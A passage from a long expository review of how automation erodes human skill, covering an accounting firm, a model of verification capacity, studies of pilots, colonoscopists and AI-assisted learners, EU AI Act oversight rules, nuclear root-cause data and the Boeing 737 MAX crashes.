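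The firm did recover. The accountants studied old files and worked out from spreadsheets how the software had made its calculations. Managers made training compulsory, set up workshops and had staff write manuals. By mid-2017 skills were clearly improving, but only after what the team leader called "really excruciating times".

The managers removed a program without finding out what it did, and these errors would probably not have occurred if they had kept it. But that decision was arguably not the only problem. The accountants were legally responsible for the reports throughout, and the firm had become dependent on a supplier that it might one day want to leave. The evidence is also limited, since it comes from 25 interviews with 16 people. Only four of them had lost the skill themselves, and nobody tested them before or after.

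### Reforms that need skilled people

Organisational reforms depend on skill too, though less obviously. Hollnagel and Dekker argue in *The ironies of human factors* that few safety measures would work if people did not vary what they do. A procedure describes the work as its author imagined it, but the real work is always somewhat different, so people have to adapt. In unusual situations, breaking a rule can be safer than following it.

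One example is a monitoring system for patients on a heart-lung machine. Before each operation, staff had to go through an elaborate routine of plugging in cables, labelling channels and arranging windows on the screen, because otherwise the anaesthetists could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They used the rearranged display so much that they began to call it the "normal" screen.

Hollnagel and Dekker see this kind of adaptation as an asset. Tucker and Edmondson would probably call it a quick fix that keeps the designer from learning about a fault. Both descriptions fit, because the routine makes today's operation safer but leaves the next hospital to discover the same problem unless somebody reports it. Hollnagel and Dekker suggest asking staff questions such as "What is the stupidest thing we're asking you to do?" They say they have learned from the answers, but give no figures.

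Reporting a problem takes skill. Even a very forgiving reporting system would not have led anyone at the accounting firm to report the missing adjustment, because nobody knew that there should have been one. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 papers on how people work with automation, describes a related problem. A company can find its automation hard to maintain once staff have forgotten how an office process works.

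### Why a better checker can mean less practice

The accounting firm's managers could be accused of complacency, but *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows that an organisation can let skill decline without being complacent. Verification capacity is people's ability to detect a specified error without the automated checker they normally use. In the paper's mathematical model, an organisation knows that skill fades, bears the full loss from every error it misses, and decides in each period how much practice and training to pay for.

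The model adds up three kinds of evidence: what people without special training would notice (0.25 units), what trained skill adds, and what the checker adds. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of sound work, the chance of detecting an error is

Φ(√total − 1.645),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. With a weak checker worth 2.25 units, the organisation chooses to maintain a skill of 5.12. The total is 7.62, and detection is 86.8 per cent. If the checker fails, 5.37 units remain and detection falls to 75.0 per cent.

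A strong checker is worth 16 units, and the organisation now maintains a skill of only 0.48. Detection is 99.3 per cent while the checker works, but when it first fails, only 0.73 units remain and detection drops to 21.5 per cent.

The formula also shows why the organisation stops paying for practice. Suppose 1,000 errors enter each system. With the weak checker, a skill of 5.12 catches about 390 errors that would otherwise get through. With the strong checker, the same skill catches only about 7 such errors, because the checker has already caught nearly all the errors. If the strong checker failed, the skill would catch more than 600 extra errors, but after a normal period the chance that the checker fails in the next one is only 3 per cent. So the organisation drops routine practice and keeps a little training, because the first units of training cost little.

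| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The strong checker is still the better choice for an organisation that cares only about average performance. Over a long simulated history that includes the failures, the organisation misses 8.8 per cent of errors with the strong checker and 15.0 per cent with the weak one. During failures alone, however, it misses 41.3 per cent with the strong checker and 23.0 per cent with the weak one. An organisation that cannot tolerate a bad week therefore needs a separate rule, such as always being able to detect at least half of the errors without the checker. This rule raises costs by about 15 per cent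 with the strong checker, but adds no cost with the other two because the organisation already keeps enough skill.

The organisation can also get through a failure without more skill by stopping the work until the checker returns or by telling reviewers to be more suspicious. If reviewers accept false alarms on 20 per cent of sound work instead of 5 per cent, detection at the start of the failure rises from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent.

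These numbers are all illustrative, and a "period" has no fixed length. The model assumes that human skill and the checker can replace each other, but if a tool makes expert judgement more valuable, better checking need not reduce practice. The model also assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works, and that people use a working checker perfectly, so it leaves out automation bias. Gan and Gan cite studies of colonoscopy and of pilots in which unaided performance was weaker after routine use of automation, but acknowledge that none isolates this mechanism.

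### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation might answer that it will retrain people when the checker fails. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill it would need until the retraining takes effect. Suppose the work requires a skill of 1, people lose 10 per cent of their skill each period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure begins. Existing skill then has to cover the decision made when the failure begins and the next three decisions.

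Starting with exactly 1 is not enough, because skill falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. Skill is intact at the first decision and has declined three times by the fourth, so an organisation that starts with K has K × 0.9³ left. For that to be at least 1, K must be at least 1 ÷ 0.729, or about 1.372. In general, if a share q of skill survives each period and training takes L periods to help, the starting reserve must be at least the required skill divided by q to the power L − 1.

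The required reserve grows with the training delay, and would be 2.09 if training took eight periods. Training already under way reduces the reserve needed. If a trainee adds 0.2 in time for the third decision, 1.125 is enough. The calculation assumes that the failure lasts for the whole interval and that checking by hand does not restore skill during that time. At the accounting firm, people relearned the work partly by doing it by hand, so the formula may overstate what some organisations need.

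Gan and Gan propose replacing the invented numbers with real ones by planting known errors in sound work and testing the same reviewers with and without the checker. The organisation would repeat the test over time with new cases and record how much each reviewer had practised. One test will not reveal a slow decline, because with 100 flawed cases and 100 sound ones, the margin of error is about twice the skill that the organisation in the table's middle row would lose in one period without practice or training.

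They also propose an experiment in which teams receive a checking tool in random order, and a separate random draw decides which teams get extra training. If people practised less but still found errors as well without the tool, the model's assumption about skill loss would be wrong for that kind of work. If a little training prevented the decline, organisations could use the better checker and still have people who can find errors without it.

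### Whether "both" avoids the question

Recommending both remedies can be a way to avoid choosing between them. In the hypothetical chemical plant, practice costs £60,000 a year and sensor maintenance costs £300,000, and either one alone would halve an expected yearly loss of £1 million. Once the practice is working, the maintenance would save only another £250,000, which is less than it costs, so the plant would be better off buying only the practice.

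But suppose supervisors are so short of staff that they cancel four out of five practice sessions. If the benefit is proportional to the number of sessions held, practice saves only £100,000. A part-time relief operator at £40,000 a year would let every session go ahead.

| What the plant pays for | Yearly spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | £1,000,000 |
| Practice, with most sessions cancelled | £960,000 |
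| Relief operator only | £1,040,000 |
| Practice and relief operator | £600,000 |
| Practice, relief operator and sensor maintenance | £650,000 |

Having a relief operator achieves nothing without the practice, which achieves little without a relief operator. Answering "both" is a substantive position for pairs like this, in which one measure keeps the other working, but it doesn't justify every organisational reform someone would like to add.

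The claim that neither remedy lasts alone is also more convincing about training than about reform. A syringe that does not fit a spinal needle goes on protecting patients even if nobody practises, whereas a skill programme needs time on the rota every month. Reforms do need skilled people to find weaknesses and deal with surprises, but these need not be the people who take over when automation fails. An engineer or an outside consultant can sometimes do this work, although the accounting firm's consultants arrived only after clients had found the errors.

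This suggests that the organisation should first ask whether it can remove the need for a person to take over, as a different connector would have done in Nottingham. If a person still has to step in, managers should set aside time for practice, give staff the authority to stop, and make someone responsible for acting on their reports. Practice should begin immediately, because the next failure may come before any larger reform is complete. Expensive reforms should follow only if their benefits justify the cost. A critic could say that this still puts the organisation first, since managers have to make the first decision, but most of the money may go on practice.

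American nuclear regulation already combines the two remedies. As Gan and Gan describe the rule, licensed reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. A manager under pressure cannot quietly cancel that practice. But a shift at a reactor that runs smoothly may include very little of what an operator would have to do in an emergency, so the rules also require yearly tests and practice with abnormal events.

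## How much skill automation costs, and whether practice keeps it

The American rule for reactor operators is based on the assumptions that people lose skill when they stop using it and that regular shifts and tests preserve it. Researchers have examined these assumptions mostly in airline pilots and in doctors who search the bowel for growths. Newer experiments involve people who learn a skill with AI help.

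An operator who fails when taking over from automation may have lost the skill, or may never have learned it because the automation was already there when she started. She may also still have the skill but be inattentive, or be trying less hard than she would if she had never had help. All of these look the same in an accident report, but practice helps mainly with lost skill. A newcomer needs to be taught from the beginning, and an inattentive expert may only need a break or a different screen.

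Researchers need careful comparisons to distinguish skill loss, failure to learn, and inattention. To show a loss, they have to test the same people before and after a period of automation, while nothing else changes. To show that automation prevents learning, they have to compare beginners who used it with beginners who did not. If the problem is inattention, performance should recover as soon as people concentrate. Hardly any study does all of this.

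### What pilots of automated aircraft keep

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots for about five hours, taking away their automation piece by piece. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, and all had learned to fly by hand. A second pilot, who worked for the experimenters, carried out the tested pilot's instructions but offered no advice.

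The pilots flew well by hand. With the autopilot off, and without the display that shows which way to steer, they strayed off course on only 1 of 48 assignments while arriving at the airport, though only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying this way. The pilots missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots on 7 of 48 assignments, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot. That difference could easily be due to chance, but a study this small could also miss a real loss of skill.

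The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks. Casner and colleagues switched off the navigation computer and its map and had the pilots navigate by radio beacon. Nearly all could still work the radio equipment, but four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must break off the landing, and three descended below the lowest permitted altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

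The experimenters also disabled the system that announces instrument failures and then made some instruments fail. When the altimeter began to lag, every pilot said that something was wrong. Five never checked the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading went wrong at once, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half set it off at least four times.

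Seven pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. The pipeline company whose controllers misread the burst at Marshall did much the same.

Nobody had tested these 16 people earlier in their careers, so the results cannot show that they had lost any skill. Navigating by beacon may always have been the harder task. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that gives better evidence of loss. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and their mental calculations got much worse. Gan and Gan cite a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues,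 which also found, across many kinds of work, that unused mental skills faded faster than physical ones. But these studies concern people who stopped an activity altogether, whereas a pilot who watches a computer navigate still gets some practice.

How much a pilot practises her skills while the autopilot is on may depend on whether she really watches the flight. About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking. With the autopilot on, 20 per cent of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 7 per cent when they flew entirely by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more tended to make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76).

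Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped following the computer's work on ordinary flights and so lost the skill. But they measured mind-wandering and errors on the same day, so some pilots may have been less attentive in the simulator, with their skill intact. The correlation is also imprecise, since with 16 pilots a measured value of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8.

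### Recent practice and precise flying

The reassuring result about pilots' hand-flying skills depends on what counts as an error. Casner and colleagues recorded an altitude error only when a pilot's altitude was off by more than 300 feet. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann measured how closely pilots kept to the ideal approach path.

They tested 126 pilots from one European airline, whose roster department picked them at random. This matters because pilots who volunteer for such a test tend to be the ones who fly well. In the simulator, the autopilot failed eight minutes before landing at Munich, in gusty wind and with cloud down to 270 feet. Each pilot then flew the approach by hand. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, a second analysis of the same flights, give the averages for the four groups:

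| Group | Landings in the past 30 days | Years since flight school | Total flying hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 16.1 | 5.8 | 3,438 |
| Short-haul captains | 16.6 | 18.1 | 11,276 |
| Long-haul first officers | 2.4 | 12.2 | 7,204 |
| Long-haul captains | 3.5 | 24.4 | 14,969 |

The middle two rows help separate the effect of recent practice from that of time since flight school. Short-haul captains had left flight school six years earlier than long-haul first officers, but they had landed about seven times as often in the past month. The long-haul pilots flew less precisely, and across the four groups, recent practice predicted precision better than years since flight school or total experience did.

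In an earlier experiment, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers exceeded the limits for a licensing test. The captains were also 20 years older on average, so this comparison alone cannot separate the effects of age and practice.

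The four-group study also has a weakness, because the short-haul pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator and the long-haul pilots flew one for the A340, which is more than four times as heavy. Airbus designed the two aircraft to handle alike, and Haslbeck and colleagues think pilots can fly both with similar precision, but nobody tested this by having the groups swap aircraft.

Differences in effort may also explain some of the gap. *Stirring the Pot* distinguishes pilots who keep correcting small errors from those who let a small, steady error stand, which takes less work. On the vertical path, short-haul pilots kept correcting in 78 per cent of cases and long-haul pilots in 57 per cent, although both groups had instructions to be as accurate as possible. A long-haul pilot who lets a small error stand might be able to correct it if she tried.

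The full title of the 2016 paper attributes the erosion to "flight deck automation", a stronger claim than the comparison supports. Long-haul pilots rarely land because their flights are long. Without an autopilot, they would land just as rarely, although they would spend many more hours steering. The study is good evidence that pilots who rarely make an approach become less precise at it, but it can't show how much of the decline automation caused.

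The simulator error rates could be too low or too high as a guide to ordinary flying. Pilots in an experiment expect something to fail, so they are probably more alert than on a real night flight, which could lower the rates. But the silent copilot in Casner and colleagues' study didn't give the help a real one would have, which could raise them.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors by their *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Some hospitals now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

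Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres were taking part in a trial that assigned AI use by date, so the same doctors continued to do some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4 per cent). The fall was 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

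The patients had changed too. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed time to see people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, which made almost no difference to the result. But they did not know why 37 per cent of the patients had come, and people on a waiting list may have fewer adenomas than others of the same age. The researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

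With the AI on, doctors in the same study found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI looks good in trials partly because the doctors it is compared with have got worse. But the lower rate also makes it more plausible that the patients changed. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both be lower than before, and the AI would still be helping a little. The gap between 28.4 and 25.3 per cent could also be due to chance.

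The fall was steepest at the two centres with the highest starting rates. At one of them, the rate fell by 12.1 percentage points from 39.7 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean. A centre with an unusually high rate over three months will usually have a lower one over the next three, even if its equipment stays the same.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Budzyń and colleagues assume that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it, which describes inattention more than forgetting. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors reading breast scans missed more when they expected a computer to help. This kind of inattention can start within a day and end just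 as quickly.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter to the journal that reuses the study's title, proposes a milder explanation. Doctors who can rely on the AI to spot growths may practise spotting less and pay more attention to other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. The letter calls this skill reallocation and considers it unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish figures don't show that patients gained elsewhere from such a shift. The letter also recommends scheduling sessions with the AI off and tracking doctors' results with and without it separately, which is good advice either way. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called their own study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

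Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
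|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegians showed no measurable loss of skill. But they had not found more polyps with the AI either, and some doctors in the study disliked its sound signal. People who pay little attention to an aid are unlikely to lose skill by using it.

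The less experienced doctors found more with the AI. Without it, their detection rate returned to where it had started, after adjustment for the kinds of patients they saw. They had not improved despite about 17 months of extra experience, which would be normal if they were like the trainees in research cited by Pedersen and colleagues, who stopped improving after their first 300 colonoscopies. Some of these doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, in one case only 14.

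Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because they tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the harm may be temporary. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), counts against that explanation. It followed one centre for three years with AI installed in half of its rooms. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved.

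An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. Three years of additional experience could also hide a small loss. The editorial wrongly reports that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, since all 19 were highly experienced.

Chance could explain much of the disagreement. By the usual formula, researchers need about 800 examinations in each period for a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, and about 3,400 for a fall half that size. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study came near 3,400, so both results would be unsurprising if AI lowered experienced doctors' detection rate by three percentage points.

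*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the time of year as another possible explanation, because the Polish study compared autumn with winter. Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which some doctors start with AI and others without, and then the groups swap. A change of season or a suspended screening programme would then affect both groups alike.

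### Learning with an AI's help

Studies of beginners can give clearer evidence, because researchers can randomly assign who gets help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes one by Shen and Tamkin from the same year. Professional software engineers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library (a package of ready-made code). Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz afterwards, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average engineer with AI did worse than about 77 per cent of those without it.

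This is a failure to acquire a skill, which Bainbridge feared would happen to the operators who came after the veterans. The experiment doesn't show that an engineer who already knew the library would forget it, or that the gap would last through months of using the library every day.

Other experiments in the review also had conflicting results for beginners. In trials with 1,222 participants, people did better while they had AI help, then 0.42 standard deviations worse without it. Fan and colleagues gave ChatGPT to some of their 117 participants, who wrote better essays but learned no more or less about the subject than the others. Contractor and Reyes found the opposite of Shen and Tamkin. Among 211 people who took a supervised test without AI, those who had previously had access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of that advantage remained a week later.

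How people use the AI might explain the difference. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gains went mainly to people who had the assistant explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their advantage once they could no longer use it. In the trials with 1,222 people, the harm fell mostly on those who asked for solutions instead of hints. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar split between engineers who stayed involved and those who handed the work to the AI.

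The experimenters decided who had access to AI, but the participants chose how to use it. Those who asked for explanations may have been keener or better prepared than those who asked for answers, and would perhaps have scored higher anyway. The results therefore don't establish that learners should ask for explanations. To test that, researchers would have to give hints to one random group and solutions to another.

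The research on pilots and doctors has a similar gap, since none of those studies randomly assigned extra practice and then tested whether it preserved skill. Haslbeck and Hoermann's comparison of fleets comes closest, and it is fairly convincing about landings. The evidence is weaker for diagnosing faults, and the pilots who reported practising with odd instrument readings did not benefit.

### Rules that count practice

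Regulators have had to set minimum amounts of practice without such experiments. American reactor operators must work 56 or 60 hours of shifts each quarter, roughly a ninth of a full-time job. The rule also requires yearly tests and rehearsals.

The American rule for airline pilots requires less. According to Gan and Gan, pilots must have made at least three take-offs and three landings in that type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. The long-haul pilots in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study, who flew for a European airline, averaged 2.4 to 3.5 landings a month, or about 7 to 10 in 90 days. That is two to three times the American minimum, yet they were still less precise than their short-haul colleagues. The minimum may be enough to keep pilots able to land, but it is too low to keep their skills at their best.

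Counting landings also leaves out the skills that were weakest in Casner and colleagues' simulator. A pilot can make three landings with every instrument working and get no practice at noticing a faulty instrument. Most pilots in the study reported practicing by hand-flying with the steering display on, but Casner and colleagues doubted that even this does much for a pilot's ability to read the basic instruments.

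In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration, citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to include manual flying in both training and ordinary flights. A joint working group of government and industry recommended the same later that year. Airlines did not have to follow this advice or report whether they did. In 2016 the Inspector General of the Department of Transportation audited the agency's work on the problem. According to Gan and Gan's summary of the audit, the agency had no procedure for making sure that pilots who manage automation also stay proficient at flying by hand, and it was poorly placed to find out how often pilots flew manually.

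Airlines do not always know how well their pilots fly manually either. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a report in the aviation training press, describes a survey of 23 airlines by Sunjoo Advani's company, International Development of Technology. About 30 per cent of the training managers and chief pilots who responded admitted they had limited knowledge of their pilots' manual proficiency. All the European respondents said they knew, which Advani found hard to believe. This small survey shows that some airlines lack this knowledge, but not how common the problem is.

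The survey comments also point to an obstacle that the 2013 advice did not address. Airlines record flight data and flag unusual deviations to catch problems early. Pilots are more likely to deviate when they fly by hand, and some avoid doing so because they "don't want to show up as being the bad guys". Less experienced pilots practise least, according to the comments. Flight-data monitoring is the kind of organisational defence that James Reason wanted, but where pilots expect blame, it discourages them from practising the skills they would need in an emergency.

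### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, applies the idea of a competent human fallback to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, and override or reverse it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

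The Act also calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias, but this may not achieve much. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that experts were as prone to the bias as anyone else and that neither training nor instructions prevented it.

The Act has no rules for how overseers should stay competent once the AI does the routine work, or for how anyone should check that they could manage without it. Suppose a company appoints an engineer with ten years' experience to oversee an AI that screens safety reports. She is competent when she starts, but three years later she may not have assessed a single report from scratch, and the Act does not require anything like the reactor operator's quarterly shifts or yearly test. Her employer could give her a batch of old reports to assess with the AI switched off, and compare her results with those from her first month.

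## What accident investigations show about where failures begin

Simulator tests can show that pilots who rarely land fly less precisely, but not how often that leads to harm, so people on both sides of the dispute turn to accident investigations. In 1990, for example, James Reason used figures from the American nuclear industry to support his argument for looking beyond operators.

### One table, two readings

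The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry runs to share safety information, analysed 180 significant events that power stations reported in 1983 and 1984. Its analysts found 387 root causes, or about two per event. They classed 52 per cent as human performance problems, 33 per cent as design deficiencies, 7 per cent as manufacturing deficiencies, 3 per cent as external causes and the remaining 5 per cent as other causes.

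They then split the human performance problems into eight kinds. Reason reports each kind as a share of the human performance problems only, so multiplying by 0.52 gives its share of all root causes.

| Human performance problem | Share of human problems | Share of all root causes | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient procedures or documents | 43% | 22.4% | 87 |
| Lack of knowledge or training | 18% | 9.4% | 36 |
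| Failure to follow procedures | 16% | 8.3% | 32 |
| Deficient planning or scheduling | 10% | 5.2% | 20 |
| Miscommunication | 6% | 3.1% | 12 |
| Deficient supervision | 3% | 1.6% | 6 |
| Policy problems | 2% | 1.0% | 4 |
| Other | 2% | 1.0% | 4 |

Reason concluded that operators had initiated only about 8 per cent of the root causes. He doesn't explain the figure, but it matches the one for failure to follow procedures. He traced most of the other root causes to maintenance work and to decisions by managers. Two other studies he cites also found that maintenance errors played a major part, and the most common human problem was leaving out a necessary step.

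Lack of knowledge or training accounts for slightly more causes than the 8 per cent attributed to operators. Reason could count it against managers, because they decide who gets training. Someone who wants to protect skill could count it as evidence for more practice and add it to the operators' share, for a total of almost 18 per cent of all causes. Both readings are fair, because the analysts recorded that knowledge was missing but not who should have supplied it, or whether the people involved had once had it and forgotten it.

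The percentages also depend on whether the unit is the problem or the event. If no event involved more than one of the 36 knowledge problems, they played a part in a fifth of the events. By the same reasoning, design deficiencies could have played a part in up to 71 per cent. Design is the largest item and deficient procedures come second, so the figures support better equipment and documents over practice or discipline. But the share for knowledge may be small partly because the plants were already paying for training, and a plant that cancelled its courses because of these figures might soon have more knowledge problems.

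### Where the search for a cause stops

Other industries blame people far more often. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on human error, reports that people in safety-critical industries commonly attribute 50 to 90 per cent of accidents to human failure. The American road-safety agency attributes 94 per cent of crashes to the driver. Companies use such figures to argue for replacing people with automation.

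Much of the gap between 8 and 94 per cent depends on where investigators stop looking for causes. The search tends to end with the person closest to the failure who could have acted differently, according to *Perspectives on Human Error*, and almost every accident has such a person.

Read and colleagues describe how pilots of the B-17 bomber in the Second World War often crashed on landing because they raised the wheels when they meant to move the flaps. "Pilot error" was a true description, but it didn't explain why they made the mistake. In 1942 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two switches were identical, sat side by side and were used one after the other at the busiest moment of the flight. He put a small rubber wheel on one and a wedge on the other, and the errors virtually disappeared. More practice would probably have helped much less, because almost all pilots,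 whatever their experience or skill, admitted to sometimes confusing cockpit controls.

An investigator can also trace causes too far back. On the B-17, someone approved the switches, someone else set that person's deadline, and a government's decision to go to war made the work urgent. These are all true causes, but the further back they are, the harder they are to change. A practical rule is to stop at a cause that someone can fix to make similar accidents rarer, which on the B-17 was the shape of the switches.

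Knowing the outcome of an event also changes how people judge it. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes an experiment in which anaesthetists rated the care in cases where the descriptions of care were the same but the outcomes differed. They consistently called the care substandard when the outcome was bad and acceptable when it was neutral. In related experiments, people who knew an outcome overestimated how predictable it had been, even after researchers had warned them about this tendency. People can judge managers as unfairly in hindsight as they judge operators, since a budget cut also looks reckless after an accident.

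Investigators may also disagree about categories. If a technician skips a step in a confusing procedure that nobody taught her, an analyst could record a deficient procedure, a lack of training or a failure to follow procedures, and each would be right. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026), two researchers sorted 100 AI incidents by whether they had happened at work. Their agreement was 0.79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is good agreement, but questions about causes leave more room to disagree than a yes-or-no question about a fairly plain fact.

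The same study's method also limited which causes it could find. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues asked workers what traits they wanted in an AI system for a given task, such as being practical rather than imaginative. A language model then read news reports of incidents and judged whether the system had shown the opposite trait, and whether the incident would have happened without it. By this test, a mismatch between the AI and what workers wanted caused 83 per cent of workplace incidents. The researchers held developers responsible for about three-quarters of the mismatched tasks, but they inferred this from a survey of the general preferences of developers who may not have built any of the systems involved. They did not examine whether a reviewer had lost her skill or had too little time, so neither could appear among the causes.

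Accident data rarely include the faults that operators deal with successfully, and this is their most serious gap. Suppose automation passes 1,000 faults a year to operators, who deal with 950. The other 50 become accidents, and every report correctly lists an operator's mistake. Operator error then appears in 100 per cent of accidents, although operators prevented 19 out of 20. If their skill fades until they can deal with only 900 faults, accidents double. If engineers halve the number of faults instead, accidents fall by half. Operator error still appears in 100 per cent of accidents in both cases, so that share can't be used to judge the value of protecting skill or of reducing faults.

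The joint government and industry group that studied how American pilots use automation tried to fill this gap by including observations of ordinary flights. Its 2013 report concluded that pilots often deal with risks before any harm occurs, and that the aviation system relies on them to do so.

### Three crews and one piece of software

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners show how much investigators can learn by examining a single case closely. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software, called MCAS, to push the nose back down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, but only if the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but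 MCAS used only one on any flight. Pilots could counter MCAS with a switch on the control wheel, but it would start again five seconds after they stopped if the sensor still showed too steep an angle.

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew took off from Bali in an aircraft with a newly fitted sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and MCAS pushed the nose down. With help from a third pilot in the spare seat, the crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser and flew on to Jakarta. In their written report, they left out the shaking column and the fact that they had cut the power. Mechanics worked on the symptoms the crew did report and released the aircraft.

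Another crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times, then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Accident counts leave out successes like the first crew's rescue, and in this case people may have died because the information was missing.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise unwanted stabiliser movement and respond correctly within about four seconds. Every 737 pilot had learned a procedure for a stabiliser that moves on its own, so the company treated the crew as a reliable defence. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) pointed out that the simulator tests behind that assumption had reproduced the stabiliser movement but not the faulty sensor, which also makes the control column shake and sets off warnings about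 speed and altitude. According to a House of Representatives committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response for faults that develop within seconds. Boeing had a fast automatic system but made a person responsible for stopping it.

### What the design inquiries found

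Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. They included Boeing's assumptions about pilots, MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its absence from the pilots' manual, a Florida repair shop's miscalibration of the sensor, and the incomplete report of the previous flight. The investigators also criticised the crew's coordination. The first officer had struggled with a checklist he should have known by heart, and his training records showed earlier difficulties.

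A panel of aviation regulators from several countries examined how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft and found that nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete system. Late in development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and the documents the FAA relied on did not make this clear.

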